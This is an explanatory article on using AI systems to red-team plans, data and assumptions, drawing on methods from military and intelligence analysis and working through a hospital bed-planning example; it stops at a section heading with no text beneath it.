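# Using AI systems to red-team data, assumptions and scenario plans

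## Where red-teaming of plans and evidence comes from, and what AI changes

Red-teaming means assigning someone to attack a piece of work before other people rely on it. The name comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. In Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. Armies and intelligence agencies later extended the term to people who question their own side's reasoning. Such people attack a dataset, the assumptions behind an estimate, or a scenario plan, which sets out several possible futures and what an organisation would do in each. An AI system can now do this, often on work that another AI system wrote.

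In the AI industry, red-teaming usually means interacting with a language model to bring out incorrect or harmful behaviour. A tester might try to coax a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, and succeeds if it complies. When an AI system red-teams a flood plan, it is testing the plan, and succeeds by finding a real fault in it. Evidence about one activity is of very little use in judging the other. Majumdar and colleagues regret that the industry has narrowed the term. In their view, red-teaming began as critical thinking about whether a project makes sense at all, and looking for flaws in a finished model leaves most of that out.

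### The parts of a setup

Suppose a city's emergency office asks a language model to write a flood plan. The plan is the *target*, and the model is its *author*, though a person can also be the author. The office then asks an AI system, the *attacker*, to find what is wrong with the plan. Each specific fault the attacker reports is a *finding*. For example, it might report that the plan lists 40 working pumps but the maintenance log lists 31. A separate system, the *checker*, tests whether the finding is true, in this case by reading the log. The *judge*, who could be the head of the office or another AI system, decides which findings count and how the plan changes in response.

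Some findings are much more important than others. If every evacuation route crosses the eastern bridge, the assumption that the bridge stays open matters far more than nine missing pumps. This is a *load-bearing assumption*, meaning that if it were false, the conclusion would change or the plan would fail.

Recall and precision measure how well an attacker does. Suppose the flood plan contains ten real faults, and the attacker reports twelve findings, six of which are real faults. Its *recall* is the share of the real faults that it finds, which is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Its *precision* is the share of its findings that are real faults, which is 6 out of 12, or 50%. Either number is easy to raise at the expense of the other. An attacker that objects to every sentence will reach nearly full recall, but the judge will have to sort through many false alarms. If the attacker reports only one arithmetic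 error that it is certain of, it has perfect precision and a recall of 10%. Recall is harder to measure than precision because nobody knows how many faults a real plan contains. Researchers get round this by adding faults on purpose, called *planted errors*, and counting how many the attacker reports.

### The human methods

AI systems that red-team plans and evidence mostly follow procedures that people developed to use on each other. The oldest is devil's advocacy, which *Smart Savvy Insightful Analytic Tradecraft to Enable Homeland Security* dates to 1587, when the Vatican appointed an official to argue against each candidate for sainthood. The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, the US Army's red-team school, describes the modern version in its *Red Team Handbook* (2012). The advocate tries to prove the opposite of a stated belief, first from the same evidence, especially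 the parts that the original reasoning left out, and then from new evidence. The advocate then lists the original belief's faulty reasons, missing reasons and unstated assumptions.

Richard Cosier, a management researcher, pointed out that dialectical inquiry requires the critic to specify an alternative course of action, while devil's advocacy does not. A devil's advocate could attack only the city's plan to evacuate by road, but a critic using dialectical inquiry would also have to propose and defend a rival plan, such as sheltering people on upper floors.

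Intelligence analysts use the key assumptions check, one of the "structured analytic techniques" that the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* presents as ways to help analysts cope with the limits of the human mind. The version that the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies taught has four steps and takes an hour or two. The analyst writes down the current conclusion, then lists every premise, stated or unstated, that must hold for the conclusion to stand. Next, the analyst asks why each premise must be true and whether it holds under all conditions. Finally, the analyst cuts the list to the premises that the conclusion cannot do without and notes what information would undermine them.

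The school also taught a much more laborious procedure, the "string of pearls". A red team breaks a plan into its tasks and lists each task's assumptions, the conditions that must be met first, and the knock-on effects. In one worked example, from Somalia, soldiers disarm the population, households can no longer defend themselves against armed intruders, crime rises, and men grow angry at the coalition that took their weapons. The team then counts how often each item recurs across the whole plan. A condition on which 15 of 20 tasks depend deserves the commander's attention, even if it looks unimportant in each task.

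In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein devised, the team imagines that the plan has already failed, totally and embarrassingly. Each member spends several minutes alone writing down what could have caused the failure. The members then read out their reasons, merge the lists and return to the plan. The Army school's handbook sets a limit of 30 minutes. Writing alone first keeps the group from settling on the first plausible explanation. Klein argued in Harvard Business Review (2007) that people who know a project's weaknesses often keep quiet during planning, and that the exercise makes it safe to speak.

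### How well the human methods work

Researchers have tested devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry for half a century, with mixed results. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies since 1969. Case and field studies, mostly with practising managers, support dialectical inquiry, while laboratory experiments, mostly with students, favour devil's advocacy. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the laboratory work also favoured devil's advocacy, which beat the ordinary practice of relying on an expert's recommendation. Dialectical inquiry showed no comparably clear advantage. Cosier thought the field evidence inconclusive and suggested that a critique alone might bring the benefit without a rival plan. That would suit AI red-teaming, since a critique is easier to request than a rival plan.

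In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) had fast-rising middle managers make strategic decisions in groups. The groups with built-in conflict made better decisions than the groups that sought consensus, but their members were less willing to accept those decisions.

Research by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth suggests that assigning someone to criticize works less well than sincere dissent. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion the group did not know, one known to agree with the assigned position, and one known to disagree with it. Judged by the number and quality of solutions people produced afterwards, the sincere dissenter did better than all three, including the advocate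 known to agree with the assigned position. By Nemeth's account in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the arguments were identical and only their sincerity differed. In an earlier study, the devil's advocate had mainly prompted people to reinforce their first opinion. Nemeth argues in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a person who truly believes something different stimulates other people's thinking in a way that a person playing a role does not.

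This result raises a concern about AI attackers, because they are always assigned critics. However, Nemeth measured what listeners went on to think and did not test whether the advocate's objections were true. The finding about the 31 pumps does not depend on the critic's sincerity, because the checker can open the log. Sincerity probably matters more for findings that nobody can look up, such as the objection that many residents will refuse to leave their homes.

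Intelligence agencies, which have trained thousands of analysts in these techniques, know surprisingly little about their effect. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, concluded that the techniques had received little systematic evaluation. In their interviews, conducted in 2014, they found no agency that routinely measured how the techniques affect the quality of analysis. Artner and colleagues also pointed to academic studies in which devil's advocacy raised people's confidence in the view they already preferred. Coulthart (2015), in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, is more favourable. Working from a random sample of more than 2,000 studies, Coulthart found moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy and a general tendency for conflict to improve analysis. (Coulthart also surveyed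 80 analysts at one agency, and one in three reported never using the techniques.)

Much of this disagreement arises because the studies compared the critic with different alternatives. An assigned critic seems to be better than no critic and worse than a sincere one. There is still a risk that people respond to the critic by holding their original position more firmly. There is hardly any evidence for or against the key assumptions check, the method that AI attackers can copy most directly.

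The premortem's reputation rests on a 30% figure that writers have reported differently. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves the ability to "correctly identify" reasons for outcomes by 30%, citing a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Collins, in *The premortem*, describes the result as about 30% *more* reasons, a count that doesn't show how many of them were correct. Collins also describes a 2010 experiment in which Beth Veinott and colleagues asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Confidence in the plan fell about twice as far after a premortem as after listing pros and cons, or cons alone. Once the students had thought of remedies, confidence rose most in the premortem group. Whether the initial drop in confidence was an improvement depends on how bad the plan was.

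### The rise and decline of military red teams

The US military went further than anyone in making this kind of criticism a permanent job. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders recognized that their planners had overrated the Iraqi security forces and had not foreseen how purging Baath party members would feed an insurgency. By most accounts, the Army opened its red-team school, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in 2004, though the U.S. Army (2014) gives 2006. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, writes that within a decade many of the military's regional and functional commands had adopted similar methods.

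Gerber served on the red team of Central Command, which covers the Middle East, in 2012 and 2013. The command's plans at the time assumed that Afghan forces would keep the Taliban from power after the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The red team challenged both assumptions. Planners acknowledged the alternatives but did very little with them, because they had no orders to write contingency plans and didn't have to show the alternatives to the people deciding. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024. A former member of the team chose these two cases, so they don't show how often the team was wrong. They do show correct findings having little effect because nobody was effectively judging between the red team and the planners. Gerber proposes requiring planners to present red-team findings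 to the commander and record their reasons for setting any aside, much as a 2015 directive already requires of intelligence analysts.

The school did not last. *U.S. Army Moves To Close Red Teaming University* (Red Team Thinking, 2020) includes a statement from its director, Mark French, that the Army would stop funding the school on 1 October 2021 and spend its $2.5 million on other priorities. Red Team Thinking, which sells red-team training, blames the Trump administration's hostility to criticism for the decision. Coffee or Die Magazine attributed it to a shift of money towards high-technology war with Russia or China. The Marine Corps had already closed its own red-team school. According to Gerber, the Army named no replacement for its school, and many commands kept "red cells" that imitate the enemy but gave up the standing teams that questioned the commands' own reasoning.

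A war game tests a plan against what an adversary might do. A plan can do well in that test while relying on a false belief about an ally's army or a supply route, so checking its assumptions is a separate job.

### What AI changes

Gerber argues that AI makes the lost work more necessary. Planning software can carry over biases from its training data, obscure its reasoning from users, and produce confident text based on unexamined assumptions. Gerber discusses AI only as an author of plans and proposes remedies for people to carry out, such as a two-hour module in basic planner training and an audit of assumptions at every plan review.

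The same technology can also take the attacker's part, mainly by reducing the time and labour that red-teaming takes. Human red teams were scarce. The Army's training ran as long as twelve weeks for some officers, and even Gerber does not think that every command needs a permanent team. A language model can go through the four steps of a key assumptions check in minutes, on every draft of every document, including routine ones that no commander would have sent to a red team. It can also easily handle the string of pearls, which is tedious for staff because there are hundreds of small entries to list and count. A model has no career to protect or colleagues to offend, so it avoids the reluctance to criticize that Klein designed the premortem to overcome. It does not make the judge's work easier, however, because there are now far more findings to read.

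Repeating a cheap attack finds more faults only if earlier runs missed them by chance. In the flood example, the attacker found six of the ten faults. If it missed the other four by chance, and each run has a 60% chance of finding any given fault, two runs will find 84% of the faults on average (1 − 0.4²) and three runs about 94%. But suppose author and attacker both assume that the mobile phone network will survive the flood. The author relies on the network for evacuation warnings, and the attacker finds no fault with that passage in any run. This is a *shared error*, a mistake that both author and attacker make, so the attacker does not report it. If all four missed faults are shared errors, recall stays at 60% however many times the office repeats the attack.

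Human red teams call it "mirror-imaging" when planners assume that an adversary will behave as they would, and the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies advised groups to include at least one outsider with a different education, culture or way of thinking. The problem is more literal with AI, because the same model can both write the work under review and attack it. This is *same-model review*, whether the attack happens in the same session or a fresh one. In *cross-model review*, a different model attacks the work, much as a human group would invite an outsider. How much of an outsider the second model is depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so choosing a different product does not guarantee different mistakes.

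## How an AI attacker goes at data, assumptions and scenarios

A dataset, an assumption and a scenario plan go wrong in different ways, so a second model does little good unless it looks in the right places for each. Suppose a hospital is planning a new building. It admits 40 patients a day, who stay 5 days on average, so on an average day it needs 40 × 5 = 200 beds. An AI author recommends 220, 10% more than that, and supports the recommendation with a spreadsheet of past stays and three scenarios for the next ten years. The multiplication is correct, so the attacker has to attack its inputs.

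### Attacking the data

The attacker starts with provenance, asking who collected the records and why. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026) does this for all 128 datasets in the UCR archive, the standard collection for testing software that classifies time series such as heart traces. It traces each dataset from the original study, through the archive's conversion of the data into a labelled task, to the split into training and test sets. Three of the datasets come from a study of whether such recordings could reveal that a pig was bleeding. The archive kept the recordings but changed the labels, so the task is now to identify which of 52 pigs produced each trace. Even if every number in the file were correct, a high score on this task would not show that the software can detect blood loss.

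In the hospital's case, the spreadsheet might come from the billing office, which opens a new record whenever a patient changes ward. A patient who spent three days on each of two wards would then appear as two stays of three days.

Next, the attacker looks for missing cases by comparing the rows with the patients who should be there. The hospital's documentation describes the data as "all inpatients", but the code that prepared the spreadsheet deletes every row without a discharge date, which removes patients who are still in hospital. Suppose ten patients arrive on the same day, eight go home after 5 days and two after 10. Their average stay is 6 days. If the hospital extracts its data after a week, the two long stays are missing and the average is 5 days. Long-stay patients are the most likely to be missing, so this error always pushes the average down. It is small in several years of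 records but large in a few weeks of them. The usual remedy is to keep the unfinished stays and treat each one as lasting at least as long as it has so far.

An attacker that saw only the documentation would miss this fault, because it is a mismatch between the documentation and the code. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), on automated audits of tests for AI agents, gives real examples. In one, the task was to compute a correlation across protein-coding genes, but the reference program first applied a filter that was not in the instructions.

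Selection is harder to spot when past decisions shaped the outcomes. A crowded hospital sends people home early, so the 5-day average may partly reflect the bed shortage that the new building is supposed to end. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) calls this decision dependency. Zhang and Coston gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic records in which some people had received an intervention, and asked for code to predict risk. The right target was the outcome each person would have had without the intervention. Under certain assumptions, the code could estimate this by training only on people who had not received the intervention. Without a hint, none of the six older models wrote code that did this for the child-welfare or healthcare data. The five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. When the prompt spelled out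 the target, the assumptions and the procedure, 99–100% of responses were correct.

These models were writing analyses rather than attacking them, but the result matters for both jobs. The models could handle the problem but mostly didn't unless the prompt mentioned it. An attacker told only to "find problems" may well miss the same gap as the author, so it is safer to ask directly whether earlier decisions affected the recorded outcomes. The attacker should read the code as well as the explanation, because in 40% of the newer models' healthcare responses, the explanation mentioned the issue but the code did nothing about it.

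Other checks are mechanical, such as looking for mixed-up units. A patient who arrives on Monday and leaves on Wednesday has stayed two nights or three calendar days, and confusing the two would change the hospital's requirement by 40 beds. Another check is for *leakage*, where information from the test set has reached the training set and makes a predictive model look better than it is. Swelam and colleagues found that 37% of the test series in one UCR dataset were identical to training series. If the hospital's author had used a model to predict length of stay, the attacker would check whether the same patients appeared in both sets.

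Ordinary code can do much of this work. *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?* (Shrestha, 2026) compared a language model with simple rules using F1, a score that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. At matching product listings, the rules scored 0.950 and the model 0.948. At finding listings with the wrong brand, the model scored 0.833 and the rules 0.721, because the model could draw on information about which companies make which products. An attacker should therefore write and run code to find duplicates and impossible values, and read the records directly to find labels that only someone who knows the subject would recognize as wrong. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes such errors in a dataset of medical calculations, including values extracted incorrectly from patients' notes and faulty rules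 for adding up a score.

Wrong labels are especially hard to find when they are all wrong in the same way. One common tool trains a model on the labels and flags any label to which the model assigns a low probability. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, explains why this fails when errors are widespread and consistent: the model learns the mistaken convention and assigns the wrong labels a high probability. This is a small example of a shared error, since the tool learned from the data it is supposed to test. If every ward in the hospital started counting a stay when the patient reached a bed, leaving out the hours or days in the emergency department, no single record would look odd. The attacker would have to compare the records with something outside the spreadsheet, such as ambulance arrival times.

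### Attacking the assumptions

The hospital is building for the next ten years, but even perfect data would describe only the past. Its plan relies on stays remaining at 5 days, but this assumption is unstated. *HiddenLens* (2026), a framework for checking software requirements, defines a hidden assumption as something that must be true for a requirement to work but that the requirement leaves out. Unlike a vague phrase such as "adequate staffing", a hidden assumption does not appear in the text, so a reader has no wording to object to.

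RAND developed a procedure for finding such assumptions, Assumption-Based Planning, while helping the US Army with long-range plans. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, divide it into five steps: identify the important assumptions, work out which are vulnerable, define warning signs, act to protect the assumptions, and prepare for their failure. To find unstated assumptions, they look for choices in the plan and ask what would have to be true of the world for each choice to be right. For example, an army's choice to stress offensive operations depends on beliefs about its enemies. A promise to produce excellent soldiers reveals very little, because no army would choose otherwise. In a draft concept for future Army operations, the team found 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated, including the assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective.

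The attacker finds the load-bearing assumptions by supposing that each assumption in turn is false. For the hospital, the list of assumptions might include 40 admissions a day, 5-day stays, enough nurses for 220 beds, and beds that any patient can use. It should also include the assumption that the hospital can plan for an average day. If patients arrive at random and independently of one another, the number in hospital varies around 200 with a standard deviation of about 14 (the square root of 200). Demand would then exceed 220 beds on roughly one day in 13, even if the average admissions and length of stay were exactly right.

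The attacker then computes the value at which the conclusion flips. The number of beds needed is daily admissions multiplied by average stay in days. With 220 beds and 40 admissions a day, the plan fails once the average stay exceeds 220 ÷ 40 = 5.5 days. At 6 days the hospital needs 240 beds. With 5-day stays, the plan fails above 44 admissions a day. Both limits are 10% above the author's figures, but the stay assumption is riskier because the missing patients bias it downwards, and there is no similar reason to doubt the admissions figure. The attacker should also test changes to both figures together. With 42 admissions a day and an average stay of 5.3 days, neither figure reaches its own limit, but the hospital needs about 223 beds.

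In Assumption-Based Planning, an assumption is *vulnerable* if a plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers. For each vulnerable assumption, the attacker names a *signpost*, an event or threshold that would show the assumption failing. Here, the signpost could be a four-week average stay above 5.3 days, counting patients who have not yet left. The hospital could protect the assumption by paying for more places in care homes, so that frail patients can leave on time. RAND calls this a shaping action. The hospital could also take a hedging action, which prepares for the assumption to fail, such as building an empty floor with the pipes and wiring for 20 more beds.

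Most of the evidence that this method works comes from the people who developed it. According to Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, a typical application finds one or two unstated assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In late 2000, Dewar's team surprised a manufacturer's head of planning by pointing out that the company's plans depended on unbroken economic growth. The downturn came before the company had fully considered the possibility. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and they judged theirs by whether planners found it useful.

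A much quicker approach would be to ask a model which assumptions matter most. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, using forecasts of 59 basketball games and 15 other events. They defined a *crux* as a question on which a model's repeated forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. They asked a model to predict the cruxes, then compared the finished forecasts in pairs to find the actual ones, and grouped questions with the same meaning. For the basketball games, only 13% of the groups contained both predicted and actual cruxes, while randomly shuffling the "predicted" and "actual" labels would have produced 39%. Extracting cruxes from a single finished forecast matched the actual ones better but still missed many. The models were mostly small, and a forecast is simpler than a plan, so the size of the gap may be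 different for larger models or for plans.

Running the author several times and comparing the results is therefore a better way to find cruxes than asking in advance. But if every run assumes 5-day stays, the comparison will not reveal that assumption, although it is the one most likely to make the plan fail. Computing flip values avoids this problem because the calculation covers every number in the formula, whether or not it varies between runs. Assumptions that aren't expressed as numbers need another method. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) describes one for AI-written software. The model that writes the code also records the choices it made without instructions, and the user can revise those records.

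*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models can name the questions most worth answering, using *value of information*, the amount in bits by which an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. Suppose the hospital puts the chance that its plan will fail at 30%, which is 0.88 bits of uncertainty. Suppose also that a count of patients still on the wards has a 40% chance of raising that estimate to 60% and a 60% chance of lowering it to 10%. The average uncertainty after the count would be 0.67 bits, so its value of information is 0.21 bits.

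Dai and colleagues had eight models propose questions about 293 events on a prediction market, then observed how far the market price moved when each answer became known. The best models only narrowly beat a baseline that picked moments at random. Reber and colleagues report scores of 0.016 bits for the strongest model and 0.007 for the baseline. More capable models did better, so newer ones have probably improved. An attacker's job is also easier in one respect, because the answer to its question is often in a file the hospital already has.

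### Attacking the scenarios

The hospital's three scenarios differ only in daily admissions (36, 40 or 42). The attacker can test them by also varying the length of stay.

| Scenario | Beds needed at 5 days | At 5.5 days | At 6 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand (36 a day) | 180 | 198 | 216 |
| Expected demand (40 a day) | 200 | 220 | 240 |
| High demand (42 a day) | 210 | 231 | 252 |

The author considered only the 5-day column, in which 220 beds are always enough. The plan's success in all three scenarios is very weak evidence of its robustness, because the scenarios share the assumption most likely to break. To find such gaps, the attacker lists the value each scenario gives to each load-bearing assumption and looks for values that are the same in every scenario. Dewar's method fills the gap by building new scenarios in which those assumptions fail. In this case, the missing scenario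 is one in which stays lengthen, perhaps because the population is ageing or care homes close.

In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues use the term "ghost scenario" for the future that an organisation's current strategy takes for granted. At Fazer, a Finnish food company, interviews with senior managers produced a list of 15 assumptions in the company's ghost scenario, which the planners and management cut to the three or four most important. At Unum, a British insurer, the strategy team prompted a language model to argue for and against each assumption and to link to its sources. The team then read the original documents instead of relying on the model's account of them. The companies judged the resulting scenarios useful, but Ramirez and colleagues, two of whom work at the companies, did not compare them with scenarios made in another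 way.

A scenario can also fail because people would not behave as it requires. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* forecast, proposes a test for this in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. The person proposing a policy tries to write a plausible, concrete story in which the policy makes things better, asking at each step what happens next. The exercise can expose six kinds of weakness:

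- appeals to popular values with no content behind them
- bad analogies
- goals whose consequences nobody has thought through
- optimistic assumptions, especially that people will ignore their own incentives
- inconsistencies
- a failure to address the main problem

The AI Futures Project checks for people ignoring their incentives by asking whether "the world is in equilibrium", meaning that every actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. The hospital's plan depends on care homes promptly accepting patients who are too frail to go home. If a care home receives the same fee for every resident, it does better by accepting the healthiest applicants and leaving the frailest in hospital. Hospital stays would then grow longer even though everyone was behaving sensibly. One reader of the article objected that some political leaders act on ego or whim.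 The group accepts that people don't always act in their own interests, and asks only that a scenario explain why when they don't.

The group's best example is a scenario it wrote in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. While writing it, the group realised that the technology for verifying such an agreement mostly did not exist yet. It added a crash programme to the scenario to develop that technology, and this also changed the group's own policy priorities. This is a single case, reported by the method's inventors, but it shows how writing out the steps can reveal a missing one.

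Scenario scrutiny has weaknesses, several of which the group acknowledges. Writing a detailed story can make the writer overconfident, and the story does not show which details the plan depends on. A bad plan can also pass the test, because it only has to succeed in one plausible future. An AI attacker can ease this last problem by writing dozens of stories, including some in which the plan fails. But language models can make almost any story read smoothly, so the judge should look for unexplained steps and give no credit for good prose.

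In a premortem of the hospital's plan, the attacker might explain why patients are lying on trolleys in the corridors two years after the building opened. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (Loweimi, Daneshvar and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking for the failure story and its early warning signs, then for the most likely failure, the most dangerous one and the biggest hidden assumption. *PreFlect* (2026), a method for checking an AI agent's plan before the agent acts, gives the attacker a list of common errors and tells it to report at most two, and only those serious enough to cause failure. That limit spares the judge a long list of trivial findings, but it also limits recall, because the attacker would report only two faults in a plan with five fatal ones.

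Some evidence suggests that imagining failure helps AI planners. *SIMMER* (2026), a test of plans that language models write for a simulated world, added instructions to check for possible failures before writing the plan. Across 100 tasks, this reduced failures in GPT-5.4's plans by an average of 1.48 per plan. Irreversible failures, the rarest kind, fell from 0.55 per plan to about 0.37. The same model both checked and planned, so a model can avoid some of its own mistakes when prompted to look for them.

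### Prompts that draw out objections

The simplest attack prompt is a short question after the model has answered. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), Hills demonstrates this on ChatGPT-4o. The model first described the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people struggle when they have many options, as well established. When asked "could you be wrong?", it brought up failed replications and critical reviews. In another demonstration, the model paired "home" and "children" with Sara and "office" and "career" with John, then pointed out the stereotype when asked the same question. Hills ran each case more than ten times with similar results, and recommends asking repeatedly for all the ways an answer could be wrong.

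These are demonstrations rather than a trial, and each began with a flawed answer, so they don't show how many false objections the question would produce about a sound one. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) is less encouraging. It studied models that, when playing survey respondents, gave kinder answers than real people do. Showing a model its first answer and challenging it did not remove the bias, but adjusting its output probabilities did. The results are compatible because Hills looked at whether the model could state an objection, while the survey study measured whether answers improved. An attacker often only needs to state the objection, provided that a checker then tests it.

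The best measurements come from *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which adapted a classic psychology experiment. A model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, proposes further sets of three, and learns whether each one fits. Models tended to propose sets that matched their current guess, which is a poor way to discover that the guess is too narrow. The researchers tried two remedies psychologists had developed for people. One told the model to propose numbers opposite in some respect to its last set, and the other had it work out the hidden rule and its complement at once. Among models that reason at length before answering, average success rose from 42% to 56%. Among models that answer directly, the averages from the published results are 19% without help, 25% with opposites and 13% with the complement, so a prompt that helps one kind of model can hurt another.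 Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested, improved only from 73% to 78%.

For the hospital, this suggests telling the attacker to look for cases where the plan would fail. If asked to "Check whether the average stay is 5 days", it may just recompute the average from the same spreadsheet. It is more likely to look for evidence that could prove the author wrong if the instruction is "Find the wards, months and types of patient with stays above 5.5 days".

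*Steelmanning* means restating a position in its strongest fair form before criticizing it. Loweimi and colleagues recommend it so that the attacker doesn't waste findings on typos and clumsy wording. They also recommend doing it before a premortem, because a failure story about a weakened version of the plan would expose faults the real plan doesn't have. They did not test either recommendation.

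Loweimi and colleagues warn that steelmanning can go wrong when the model quietly repairs the plan and then approves the repaired version. Asked for the strongest case for 220 beds, the attacker might add that the hospital could open an overflow ward in winter. Nobody has proposed or budgeted for such a ward, and including it would hide the shortage that the attacker is meant to find. They suggest restricting the attacker to the strongest version that the plan's own text supports, and having it list any repairs separately. The judge would then see both the shortage and the overflow ward, listed as a possible repair.

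## How the attacker, the checker and the judge are set up

A well-written prompt directs the attacker's search, but whether the hospital ends up with a better plan also depends on what the attacker can read, which model it runs on, who tests its findings and who rules on them. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) defines terms for several of these choices. It describes four kinds of independence between a reviewer and the model that wrote the work, plus *information restriction*, which can be added to any of the four.

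| Term | Meaning | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| Context independence | The reviewer cannot see the conversation in which the author wrote the work | The attacker starts a new session, without the chat that led to 220 beds |
| Temporal independence | The reviewer makes a single pass and remembers no earlier round | The attacker has not read last week's findings |
| Structural independence | The reviewer does not work under the author, so it has less reason to defer | The attacker reports to the judge, not to the planning agent |
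| Model independence | The reviewer is a different model, usually from another developer | A second company's model attacks the plan |
| Information restriction | The reviewer gets the work but not the original request | The attacker does not know what the hospital's board asked for |

A review described as "independent" may have only one of these properties. The same model in a fresh session has context independence but not model independence. A rival company's model provides model independence, but it lacks context independence if it reads the author's explanation first. A reviewer with all five properties can still make the same error as the author.

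### What the attacker reads and remembers

An attacker that sees only the plan, not the request behind it, cannot excuse a fault on the grounds that the request seemed to allow it. But it also cannot tell whether the plan answers the right question. A sound plan for 220 adult beds would look fine even if the board had asked for a children's hospital. Showing the attacker the request solves this problem, but the attacker may then accept the request's premises. If the request asks how many beds the new building should have, for example, the attacker may not question whether the hospital needs a new building.

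The author's reasoning is the riskiest thing to give the attacker, because the attacker would read the case for each choice just before trying to doubt it. Song describes a pilot in which a worker, a verifier and a director ran in sequence. The later stages could read the earlier conclusions and only agreed with them. The author's code and data are evidence, though, and the attacker needs them to find faults such as the deleted rows for patients still in hospital. A sensible default is to give the attacker the plan, the data and the code, and to withhold the chat and any covering explanation. A separate attacker can then compare the plan with the request.

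Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, ran eight AI research agents on 100 tasks each, from the first idea to a final self-review, and used another AI system to diagnose their failures. In one run, an agent studying the history of ideas about heredity inherited its thesis from a source paper, which held that diagrams had closed off a debate. In its self-review, the agent acknowledged that it had only inferred the diagrams' causal role, and asked for evidence of how readers had responded to them. It did not consider whether it was simply repeating the source, although it had listed rival explanations, including institutional authority and a much larger sample. The automated grader gave the run full marks.

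Fei and colleagues chose this single run to illustrate a type of failure. A fresh session probably would not have helped if the new reviewer had received the same source paper as background. Fei and colleagues point out that when an agent never considers a second hypothesis, its records contain nothing to compare with the first. The attacker's brief should therefore ask for a list of the premises the plan took from elsewhere, with at least one alternative to each.

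When a model reviews work in the same session that produced it, the author's arguments are still in the model's input, and the model tends to defend them. A fresh session removes those arguments, but not any errors that the author and reviewer share because of their training.

Repeated rounds within a session can also add false positives. Asking the attacker to look again for anything it missed implies that there is something to find, so it will usually report something, whether or not the problem is real. In an earlier experiment by Song, a second round produced 62% more false positives and no better recall. An office that wants several attacks should run them in separate sessions and merge the findings. Another attack makes sense once the author has revised the plan, because the attacker then has a new version to examine.

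### Several attackers, and several models

Giving each attacker a different role is meant to keep them from all looking at the same part of the plan. A hospital might have one attacker think like a statistician, another like a ward manager and a third like the owner of a care home.

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) builds two such panels into a system that carries out scientific research. Before any experiment, an Innovator proposes risky hypotheses, a Pragmatist considers whether there is enough time and hardware, and a Contrarian looks for weaknesses and other explanations. After the experiments, an Optimist points out the strong results, a Skeptic challenges their statistical significance, and a Methodologist checks whether others could repeat the work. A synthesizer in each panel then combines the three contributions. The first panel's synthesizer produces two to four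 testable hypotheses, and the second's separates the claims that the results support from those they don't.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on ten topics, keeping the best of three attempts at each. Without the panels, the average quality of the finished papers fell from 5.62 to 4.25 out of 10. This suggests that the panels are useful, but removing them also removed a lot of the model's work, so the result does not show that the roles themselves raised the quality. In the comparison with rival systems, every system ran on the same model, GPT-5.3-codex, so roles such as the Contrarian and the Innovator could still make the same errors.

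The synthesizer is also a weak point if the aim is to find faults. Suppose the statistician notices the deleted patients, but the other two attackers find no fault with the plan. A balanced summary could easily reduce a fatal objection to a minor caveat. Passing on each finding separately is safer, because one correct finding is enough to reject a plan, however many attackers missed it.

Changing the model targets shared errors more directly than the other choices do, but the second model may be weaker, or may flag things only because it doesn't recognize them. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a test on AI-written software, a verifier from another provider caught fewer planted faults than a fresh session of the model that wrote the code. If two sessions are available, using one on each model is a reasonable hedge.

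A second model also doesn't help if both models depend on the same faulty evidence. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on AI agents in chip design, warns that running one flawed check through several models does not multiply confidence. It recommends requirements written by someone other than the author, several methods of verification, and test material the author has never seen. Two models that average the same incomplete spreadsheet will both report 5 days. Giving one of them the ambulance records would probably help more than adding a third model.

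### Why finding faults and checking them are separate jobs

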